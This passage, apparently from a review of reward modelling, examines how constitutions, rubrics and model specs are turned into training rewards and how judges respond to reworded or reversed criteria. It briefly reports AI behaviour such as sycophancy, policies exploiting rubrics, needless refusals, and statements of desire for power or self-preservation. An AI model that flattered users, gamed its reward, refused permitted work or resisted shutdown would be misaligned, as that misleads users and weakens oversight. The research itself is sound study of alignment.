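| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

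All the rubrics used the implicit version. Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer did about as well as rubrics written by people, so the knowledge in a rubric seems to matter more than who wrote it. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts. But having a separate rubric for each prompt makes it hard for a developer to change one preference everywhere. The medical training set has 20,000 rubrics, so there is no single sentence to edit. The developer has to change the instructions for writing rubrics, and the new rubrics may express the change unevenly.

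Rubrics can also supplement rewards that software computes by checking a final answer. For example, a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining the two did better than either alone. A policy may learn to exploit a rubric, a problem covered in the later discussion of policy training.

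### Judges that write their own principles

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek went further and had the judge write its own principles. Its model DeepSeek-GRM, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reads a question and some responses, writes principles suited to them, criticises each response by those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10. The model is a borderline case for this section because it was specially trained, but the training began with an observation about ordinary prompted judges.

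On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma 2, an open model, gained more, going from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones. On a second test, about following precise instructions, self-written principles helped neither model. Because the researchers used the correct answers to select principles, the higher figures indicate how much suitable principles could help, not how accurate a judge would be on new questions.

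Liu and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 to write better principles. In the main stage, the model wrote principles, criticism and scores, and received a reward of +1 if the scores put the best response first and −1 otherwise. The finished model averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that did not write principles. Because each attempt can produce different principles, the researchers also ran the model 32 times and added up the scores, which raised the average to 71.0%. Using a second model to pick out the more reliable attempts raised it to 72.8%.

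These gains are improvements in how often the model agrees with existing labels, and those labels also determine which principles count as good. If people preferred flattering answers, training would reward principles that favour flattery. A developer could still supply principles by hand, but the experiments don't test whether the model would follow one that conflicts with the preferences in its training data.

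### Teaching the policy the text

In all the methods so far, the judge or the reward model receives the text and the policy doesn't. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which both do. OpenAI used it for its "o-series" reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. A model receives a safety-related prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy. It reasons about the policy and answers.
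2. A judge that also has the policy text filters out poor examples.
3. The software removes the policy text from the prompts, and the policy trains to reproduce the reasoning and the answers without it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge, still with the policy text, supplies the reward.

OpenAI reports that the first of these models, o1, resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless requests. The text affected o1 through both imitation and reward, and comparing the finished models can't separate their effects. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the method as a whole, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

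*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores a response's safety, meaning how well it follows the written content policy, and another scores its helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, which both lie between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety earns 0.27, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives and scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety earns 0.50. Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero earns zero however helpful it is, whereas in the weighted sum used by Mu and colleagues, helpfulness could make up for it.

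OpenAI also rewrote part of the content policy to disallow answers that would make harmful action materially easier, rather than requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Of two otherwise similar models, the one trained the new way gave safer answers to requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. This is one of the few published cases of a laboratory changing both a steering text and a trained model. However, the new training also used a different reward formula and different examples to imitate, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording.

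The methods differ most in what a developer has to redo after editing a sentence:

| Method | When a model reads the text | What an edit requires before the policy is retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | When labelling pairs | New labels and a new reward model |
| Rule-based rewards | At every scoring | A revised grader prompt and newly fitted weights |
| Rubrics as rewards | At every scoring | New rubrics for the affected prompts |
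| DeepSeek-GRM | At every scoring, after writing the principles itself | There is no fixed text to edit |
| Deliberative alignment | At every scoring, and when writing examples | New examples |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both use them in training. Neither has fully explained how it turns the text into a reward.

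In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution for its Claude models. The company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says all other training should be consistent with it. In an accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Reward models train on rankings, so the constitution probably affects rewards in some form. But Anthropic doesn't specify in these documents whether a judge receives the whole constitution or selected passages, whether any reward model still reads it during reinforcement learning, or how much weight it has next to human preferences and other rewards. An outsider therefore can't tell what editing a sentence would change, or how soon.

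OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec* (2025), whose October version states that the company is training its models to align to the document's principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation". The Model Spec is written mainly for people, usually describes behaviour planned for up to three months ahead, and deliberately leaves out the training recipe. OpenAI writes that no single method teaches everything in it.

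The Model Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction. The reward model for GPT-5's safety training took as input a specification for each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. The public text may therefore differ from the reward model's specifications, and one may change without the other.

OpenAI says its models still depart from the Model Spec because training may lag behind an update, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, can't cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios that the company released in March 2026 to measure how closely its models follow the document. Such tests can show that a model follows a section of the document, but not that the section's wording caused it to.

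### Changing the constitution and retraining

The direct way to test a constitution's effect is to train two models that differ only in their constitution. Bai and colleagues informally did something close to this. Their assistant had become harsh towards people who made harmful requests, and it added stock phrases of reassurance to many answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, and the assistant's behaviour seemed to improve, but they give no measurements.

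Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, replaced the whole constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public proposed and voted on guidelines for AI behaviour, and the researchers grouped the successful ones, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the model's performance as equal or even superior to that of a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. This is reassuring about quality but is weak evidence that a constitution steers the model. Two constitutions can produce equally capable models because both work well or because neither has much influence, and when every principle changes at once, researchers can't trace a difference in behaviour to one of them. *C3AI* noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained in this way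 follows a specific principle.

One remedy is to include a rule that no model would follow by accident. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses constitutions that require a preference for six listed cheeses. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had no such preference before training, so any that appears must come from training on the constitution. The researchers wrote three constitutions with the same five rules but different reasons for obeying them. They trained the model on each, partly with rewards from a judge that was given that constitution. Because the rules are the same, they can test the effect of the reasons separately.

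Retraining a model after every amendment to its constitution can take too much effort. For this reason, *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for continually revising a constitution but tests it only with simulated participants.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a way to make controlled changes with fewer resources. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria, of which 89 were relevant to their experiments. The model to be trained scored a set of responses on each criterion and ranked them with guidance from the constitution. The researchers estimated a weight for each criterion from these rankings. They could then change one or two weights, select the highest-scoring response to each prompt from the same set of candidates, and train the model to imitate the selected responses.

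To shift political lean, for example, they used the reward

R + β · (conservative argumentation − liberal argumentation).

Suppose response A has a baseline reward of 2.0 and scores 1 for conservative and 3 for liberal argumentation, while response B has a baseline reward of 1.8 and scores 3 and 1. With β = 0, training uses A. With β = 0.1, A's reward falls to 1.8 and B's rises to 2.0, so training uses B instead.

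In all three models tested, a larger β made answers more conservative, including on topics absent from training, and had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, which the researchers expected because the two goals conflict.

The estimated weights rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's stated opinion for its own sake, even though they were derived from rankings by a judge guided by the constitution. After the researchers penalised sycophancy directly, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions. In their controlled changes, however, the researchers varied only the weights and kept the wording of the criteria fixed. A developer who edits a sentence of the constitution still depends on a language model to translate the new wording into criteria and scores.

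## Writing the phrase, principle or rubric

For a similarity scorer, the writer's main choice is how to describe the finished state, as Baumli and colleagues found with their templates. Judges and principle-following reward models can handle more complicated text, so the writer has more to decide. "Be concise but complete" is a typical instruction that leaves most of these decisions open. Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from bathroom tiles, and a judge has to score four answers by that instruction:

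| Answer | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 words | Names a bleach cleaner and explains how to apply it |
| B | 120 words | The same, with a warning not to mix bleach with other cleaners |
| C | 400 words | The same as B, with a history of household mould |
| D | 90 words | The same as B, in fewer words |

The writer probably wants B or D to win. But A is the most concise, and a judge could reasonably call C the most complete.

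### General and specific principles

A text can name a broad aim or a particular behaviour. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted a reward model that gives low scores to statements in which an AI expresses a desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk or an identity of its own. They wrote four specific principles for each of these five traits and nine general principles about the good of humanity, including one on which response is "less existentially risky for the human race". They then produced labels and trained reward models as in Constitutional AI.

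Two of the reward models were trained on the same questions and responses, so any difference between them came from the principles. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on insistence on self-identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general principles also worked only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

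The general principles gave more accurate reward models on ordinary harmful content, which the specific principles didn't target. Specific text therefore gave better control over the behaviour it named, while general text covered more. The drawback of general text, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, is that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. This may favour the perspectives most common there, and the writer can't easily tell in advance whether it will. The word "complete" has the same problem on a smaller scale.

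*C3AI* tests how to phrase a principle. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, chose between two responses in 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles. On average, its choice matched the response people had preferred 57.8% of the time. Positive wording, such as "most reliable", raised the odds of a match by 27% compared with negative wording, such as "least unreliable". That would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%. Describing an action instead of a character trait helped much less.

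These figures measure agreement with people's general preferences, not adherence to the principle. A principle against giving financial advice matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time, perhaps because few of the conversations were about money. It might still work well in those that were.

The researchers then trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and had a judge compare its responses with those of the original model, one principle at a time. The trained model won 63% of comparisons under a principle against aggression but only 25% under one about putting humanity first. The researchers conclude that models follow specific, negatively worded principles more easily than abstract, positive ones. The evidence for negative wording is weak. All the training conversations came from a harmlessness dataset, which suits prohibitions, and the principle with the lowest win rate, 23%,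 was negatively worded.

### When two criteria disagree

In the mould example, concision favours A and completeness favours B. Suppose the better answer on each criterion gets 1 point and the other gets 0, and let w be the weight of completeness and 1 − w the weight of concision. Then

reward(A) − reward(B) = (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w.

A leads by 0.4 when w is 0.3, and B leads by 0.4 when w is 0.7. "Be concise but complete" is consistent with both weights, so even a judge that measures both qualities perfectly can't use it to pick a winner.

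Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied what judges do in such cases. They generated 4,200 pairs of short answers with five yes-or-no criteria, such as correctness and format. In the main test, six open-weight judges received only a list of which answer had won each criterion. To win overall, an answer had to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The judges were instructed to mark every conflict as undetermined and not to decide by counting criteria. All six correctly judged every pair without a conflict. In the 1,345 conflicts, they still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the judge.

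The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases the judges picked the same answer both times, and it was always the answer that had won more criteria. When both answers had won the same number of criteria, the judges either named no winner or picked whichever was labelled A.

If a judge counts criteria, a quality's weight depends on how many criteria cover it. A writer who splits "complete" into three criteria and leaves "concise" as one may triple the influence of completeness without meaning to.

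Those judges answered without reasoning first. With reasoning on, three judges broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning doesn't help if the text contains no rule to follow. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, read the answers themselves in 400 presentations of a conflict. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the rubric left the trade-off open, it named one 176 times, and in 119 of these it didn't state the preference it had relied on. The output format also differed between the two conditions, but the change from 0 to 176 is probably too large for that to explain.

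### Stating a priority

The writer can settle the conflict by replacing the instruction with "Judge completeness first, and consider concision only if two answers are equally complete." B now beats A because B contains the warning.

An experiment in the appendix of *RewardAnything* supports this change. The researchers gave their trained reward model different principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a correct, plain answer competes with a wrong, elaborate one. The model was right 81.6% of the time with "Focus more on correctness; consider length only if correctness is equal", and 82.5% with a principle that made correctness the only criterion. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance.

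The researchers also compared principles that differed in clarity: a vague one ("Good responses are preferred"), a list of aims ("Good responses should be accurate and detailed"), and a longer text with rules for combining the aims. The longer text did best. The list could do worse than the vague principle, which the researchers attribute to the model having to balance the aims by itself.

RM-Bench scores answers on correctness whatever the principle says, which explains part of the result. The wrong answer in this test is the detailed one, so a principle that asks for detail favours it, and a lower score may partly reflect the model following the principle. The longest principle also states that a correct, concise answer beats an incorrect, detailed one, which describes the test's hard cases almost exactly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model follows a stated priority,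 but weaker evidence that structured text is better in general.

A strict priority may be stronger than the writer wants, since even a trivial gain in completeness then outweighs any amount of extra length. The writer can instead give each criterion a range of weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on human ratings with four criteria, each weighted between 20% and 40%. If three criteria favour one answer and the fourth favours the other, the three have a combined weight of at least 60%, so the answer they favour is always preferred. If two criteria favour one answer, one favours the other and the fourth is tied, the ranges don't determine a preference, because each side could have a weight of 40%.

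This range settled 80.5% of comparisons, compared with 78.0% for the rule that leaves every conflict undecided. The additional verdicts contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts on pairs without a conflict.

### Thresholds and ties

Putting completeness first creates a new problem. A judge may count C's history of mould as extra completeness, and C would then beat B and D. The writer can prevent this by defining both words:

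"Completeness is the number of these points that an answer covers: which cleaner to use, how to apply it, and the danger of mixing bleach with other cleaners. An answer is concise if it has at most 150 words."

B, C and D now cover three points each, and C ranks below the other two because it is too long. A covers two points and comes last. Counting points works better here than a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, under which A would be no more complete than a three-word reply that covers nothing.

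The evidence for checkable definitions is indirect. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language-model judges agreed with the majority of human experts 78–84% of the time on whether a response addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. The judges were also stricter, agreeing in only 22–49% of cases where the experts marked a criterion as satisfied. The researchers suspect that judges and experts treat partly fulfilled criteria differently. A threshold would specify how much is enough, but they did not test whether adding one raises agreement.

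Pan and colleagues provide separate evidence that people mean different things by the same criterion, such as helpfulness, a disagreement that ranking the criteria by priority can't resolve. They applied a fixed rule to human scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and compared the result with one person's overall preference. The rule picked the wrong winner in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of three other people.

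The mould instruction still lacks a rule for ties. B and D both cover three points in fewer than 150 words, so a judge that has to name a winner may pick whichever one the prompt labels A, as Pan and colleagues' judges sometimes did when the criteria split evenly. The writer can add "If two answers are equal on both counts, give them the same score," so that the policy doesn't learn a preference the writer never had. Judges seem able to follow such a rule, since all six open-weight judges recognised all 289 pairs of equal answers when the prompt included a verdict for ties.

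If the writer instead let the shorter answer win, cutting words would always help an answer win, even if it was already within the 150-word limit.

### Several criteria in one prompt

The developer also has to decide whether the judge checks all the criteria in one prompt or each in its own. A single prompt takes less compute, but *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion often changes when others are in the same prompt.

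The researchers had open models judge answers to medical questions from HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per answer. When Qwen3-32B judged all the criteria together instead of separately, 88.7% of its verdicts stayed the same. But the full set of verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of answers, which had varying numbers of criteria. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰). Random variation explains little of the change, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

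The effect grows with the number of criteria. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion, its scores moved by 0.20 points on average with two criteria in the prompt and by 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the scores.

Judging each criterion in a separate prompt makes verdicts more stable, but not always more accurate. The two larger models agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, slightly more often when they judged criteria separately, while the two smaller ones agreed with it more often when they judged them together. Related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

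Judges also make mistakes when they consider one criterion at a time. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 425 prompts with images, each with two responses and human verdicts on criteria such as factual accuracy and expressiveness. They chose difficult pairs. On open-ended tasks, the best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the right verdict on a single criterion 70% of the time but was right on every criterion for only 33% of the prompts. On reasoning tasks, the figures were 81% and 53%.

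For 206 of the open-ended prompts, people preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on others. In 35% of these, o4-mini chose the same response under every criterion. Training judges on overall preferences did not reliably help. Of two judges built on the same open model, one became more likely to change its verdict between criteria and the other much less likely. Stronger models have appeared since this test, so current judges may do better.

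In the mould example, software can count the words, so the judge only has to answer three short questions about content. Putting each question in its own prompt would take little extra compute.

### Criteria that the text omits

A judge can't apply a criterion that the text doesn't contain. If the writer forgot to include the warning about bleach as a criterion, answer A would cover both remaining points in 40 words and tie with B and D. The judge would have followed the text correctly, but the policy would earn full reward for answers that leave out the warning.

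Kundu and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. A policy trained only on their principles about the good of humanity became less helpful and somewhat evasive. When they added human comparisons of helpfulness to the reward model's training data, the policy remained helpful and was nearly as harmless as one trained with the more detailed principles of Constitutional AI.

The list of points in the mould instruction also works for only one question, so a developer with thousands of prompts needs a language model to write the lists. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested this in *The Coverage Selection Gap* on four legal and business tasks for which experts had already written 58 to 73 criteria per task. Their system searched the documents in several ways, for example by following one company or person across files, and proposed between 336 and 478 criteria per task. Together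 these covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

A rubric with 400 criteria is impractical, so the system ranked them without access to the experts' list. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of that list. Choosing 60 with the experts' list available reached the full 87.6%, so the ranking had left out important criteria. It favoured criteria that resembled many others, which tends to select several versions of the same requirement. A better method would choose each criterion for what it adds to those already selected.

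Proposing more criteria in the same way raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points, while each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 points. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria also judged whether they matched the experts'.

### Whether longer and more exact text is better

The mould instruction has grown from 4 words to 65, and every addition fixed a specific fault. However, several findings suggest that more detail does not always help.

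In *C3AI*, a model trained on 15 of the 58 principles did about as well as one trained on all of them. The 15-principle model resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers and gave fewer needless refusals, but it did slightly worse on a test of misuse. The researchers chose the 15 partly because they overlapped little, so many of the other 43 were probably redundant.

The best text for a judge may also differ from the best text for a person. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that judges tended to agree more with people when the judges received instructions optimised for machines and the people kept the original ones. It also found that examples, added context and separate prompts for each criterion tended to raise agreement, while more complex rubrics lowered it.

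Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, directly tested the effect of more exact wording. Five judges from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chat responses using existing rubrics. The researchers found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly, in some cases with examples. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

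On the summaries, the judges agreed more with each other after the disputed clauses were rewritten. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, rose by 0.069 from 0.577. Rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect on alpha. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, though this could be chance.

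A likely explanation is that the rewritten clauses led all the judges to adopt the editor's reading, which wasn't necessarily the experts'. The 150-word limit carries the same risk, because every judge would apply it identically even if the users who asked about mould would have been happy with 200 words.

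## Testing whether a change of words changes the reward

Changing the text's meaning and counting how often the verdicts change with it is a more direct check of steering than agreement between judges.

### The reversal test

A reversal test holds the responses fixed and reverses the steering text:

1. Collect pairs of responses that clearly differ in the quality the text names, such as length.
2. Write the text and its opposite, for example "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the longer answer".
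3. Have people confirm that each pair has a different winner under each text.
4. Score both responses under both texts and change nothing else in the prompt.
5. Count a correct reversal if the right response wins both times.

The flip rate is the share of pairs with a correct reversal. Another useful measure is accuracy over all the verdicts, two for each pair. A model that ignores the text gives the same verdict twice, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, however good its general taste is, and its flip rate is 0%. A model that guesses at random also has an accuracy of about 50%, but its flip rate is about 25%. In general,

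accuracy = ½ + ½ · (share of correct reversals − share of wrong reversals),

where a wrong reversal means that the verdict changes but is wrong under both texts.

Suppose 130 of 200 pairs reverse correctly, 60 keep the same verdict, and 10 reverse wrongly. The flip rate is 65% and the accuracy is 80%. The standard error of the flip rate is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from about 58% to 72%.

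That margin assumes 200 independent tests. If the developer used ten texts with 20 pairs each, the tests are not independent, because a scorer that misreads a text will probably fail on many of that text's pairs. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same text widens the margin to about 11 points. In that case, writing more texts helps more than collecting more pairs for the same texts.

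### Benchmarks that a model can pass without the text

A model can do well on an ordinary benchmark even if it ignores the text, as the 67.4% on RABench without any principles showed. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case in Preference Bench, which has 1,998 comparisons, each with a criterion to judge by. Prometheus-2, a judge trained on similar data, was right 95.0% of the time without the criterion and 95.1% with it. The criterion almost never changes which response is better, so scores on the benchmark don't show whether a judge uses it.

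Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses in which the preferred response changes with the context. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. Which one is better depends on which subject the criterion calls for. In another version of the dataset, the context is a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and the reward model has to infer what the student would want.

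| Model | No context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same model after training on reversing pairs | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People, on 100 samples | – | 97% | 95% |

The scores without context are close to but not exactly 50%, presumably because the test did not use both contexts for every pair. GPT-4 Turbo's 75% accuracy with a scenario means that correct reversals exceeded wrong ones by only about 50 percentage points. These models are from 2024, so the accuracy levels are out of date, but the last two columns still show that a text naming the wanted quality steered every untrained model better than a text that only implied it.

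Training on reversing pairs nearly closed this gap, though the trained model had an advantage because the test came from the same generator as its training data. On a separate dataset, where the context was a system prompt (standing instructions to a chat assistant), accuracy rose from 68% to 79%, which suggests that some of the skill carries over to other kinds of text.

Pitis and colleagues also tried a blunter reversal by adding an instruction to Preference Bench that called for bad examples and told the model to give poor responses higher ratings. If the model complied, its agreement with the original labels should fall far below 50%. Agreement fell from 85% to 31% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 92% to 31% for the larger Llama model, but only from 88% to 87% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct.

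A developer can also find reversals without rewriting anything, because people often prefer one response for its accuracy and the other for its style. The image benchmark by Xiong and colleagues contains 782 such conflicts between two criteria. GPT-4o was the best judge on open-ended tasks, with both verdicts right in 45% of conflicts, and o4-mini was the best on reasoning tasks, with 66%. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. UnifiedReward, a judge trained on overall preferences, scored 8% on the open-ended tasks, worse than guessing, because it usually chose the same response under both criteria.

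### Reversed criteria and unchanged verdicts

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran reversal tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, which read one response at a time and judged whether it satisfied a criterion. The conversations and criteria came from HealthBench, and two other small models, Gemma and Llama, wrote the responses. For 1,000 conversations, Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

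A companion test kept the criterion fixed and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs.

| What changed | Verdict changed as intended | Verdict changed the wrong way | "Satisfied" both times | "Violated" both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion, with Gemma's responses | 16.8% | Not measured | 0.8% | 82.4% |
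| The criterion, with Llama's responses | 32.2% | Not measured | 3.1% | 64.7% |
| The response | 37.7% | 17.8% | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The flip rates for reversed criteria are very low, and even these may be overestimates. The researchers had no independent labels for these responses, so they counted a change in either direction as intended. They also ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0, at which the same prompt can produce different answers, and did not repeat the run to measure how often that happened. Some of the flips may therefore be due to chance.

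However, the judge was also poor at telling good responses from bad ones. With the response reversed, its accuracy by the formula above was only 60%. It may have understood many of the reversed criteria but misjudged the responses.

The test items may also be flawed. Suppose the original criterion is "states the correct dose" and the rewritten one is "states an incorrect dose". A response that mentions no dose violates both, so a judge that returns "violated" twice is right. This explanation fits the table, where the judge returned "violated" twice for most of Gemma's and Llama's responses, but much less often for responses that Mistral-7B had written with the criterion in mind. A safer reversal would be "does not state the correct dose", because every response satisfies exactly one of the two versions.

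Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without the response. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable this way, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. The reversal tests are better evidence, but they cover only one small judge on items that another small model wrote.

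A test can separate errors in reading the instructions from errors in judging the responses by giving the judge the score for each criterion. When Pan and colleagues supplied these results in the prompt, their reasoning judges almost never broke an explicit rule. They also had judges apply the same kind of rule to real answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The rule allowed no winner in these cases, but GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of 45 presentations, and an open-weight judge did so in 25 of 29. Judges that can apply a rule may still break it on real answers because they score the individual criteria differently from people.

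### Renumbering a scale

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5, and the steering text defines what each number means. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers and kept the criteria, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". Software then converts each score s back to the original scale as 6 − s. The standard of quality is the same, so the converted score should match the original one. Scale reversal is the counterpart of a reversal test, because it should change only the raw number, not the judgment.

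Some scores will differ anyway, because a judge doesn't always repeat its own score on an identical prompt. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by running the normal prompt twice. They subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed scales from the agreement between the two normal runs. The results for SummEval, a set of news summaries, show why the correction matters:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed scales agree | Difference |
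|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | about 0.04 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

Gemma-4-31B almost always repeats its score when nothing changes, so renumbering explains most of its disagreement. Much of gpt-5.4's disagreement would have occurred without renumbering. The two models look equally robust if this correction is left out.

The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 35 combinations, the difference exceeded 0.02, their threshold for a meaningful effect. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when they checked a summary's facts against the article, and most affected when they rated its coherence or relevance. The researchers hypothesize that the number on the scale has more influence when the judge has nothing definite to check.

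A bias towards certain numbers can do harm by changing the order of the rewards, which it would not do if it raised them all equally. On another benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, gpt-4o-mini ranked the evaluated language models quite differently on the two scales, with a rank correlation of only 0.29.

Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each response on both scales and averaging the results. Suppose a response deserves a 3 and the judge's scores are half a point too high on average. The normal scale gives 3.5. The reversed scale also gives 3.5, which converts to 2.5 on the normal scale, and the average of the two is 3. The errors cancel fully only if the upward bias is equally strong on both scales.

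Averaging a normal run with a reversed run brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. On benchmarks with a known winner for each pair, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise, so the researchers also compared this mixed average with the average of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, using four judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average was clearly better than both in none of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, for example, it was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Mixing directions saves the developer from choosing one, but it takes two runs instead of one and may be no more accurate than using the better direction twice.

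### Paraphrases that should leave the verdict alone

A paraphrase test also keeps the meaning fixed, but changes the words instead of the numbers. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under two instructions each, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They corrected for repetition in the same way as Kim and colleagues. The average cost of rewording, in percentage points of agreement, was:

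| Task | Agreement lost |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the losses for coherence and correctness were clearly above 2 points. Exact agreement is harder to reach on a five-point scale, but coherence still had the largest loss when they reduced the scale to two levels. These results are a reason to prefer comparisons over ratings when a judge supplies the reward.

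Their results also show that the correction can make an inconsistent judge look more stable than it is. On coherence, Llama 3 8B always repeated its own score when the wording stayed the same, but it gave the same score under both wordings only 67% of the time, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its score 67% of the time and kept it under rewording 62% of the time, a loss of 5 points. DeepSeek's loss was smaller because its frequent disagreement with itself left less agreement for rewording to remove.

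For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from a judge that gives the same judgment again less than 90% of the time on a task. gpt-5.4 repeats its judgments at a rate of only 0.862 on SummEval, so by that standard its small difference there is not good evidence that it follows the scale.

Similarity scorers largely fail to represent negation, and judges still have trouble with it. For *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, in Korean and English. They phrased each criterion as a plain statement and as a negated sentence with the same meaning. They also phrased it with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and with an equivalent exception.

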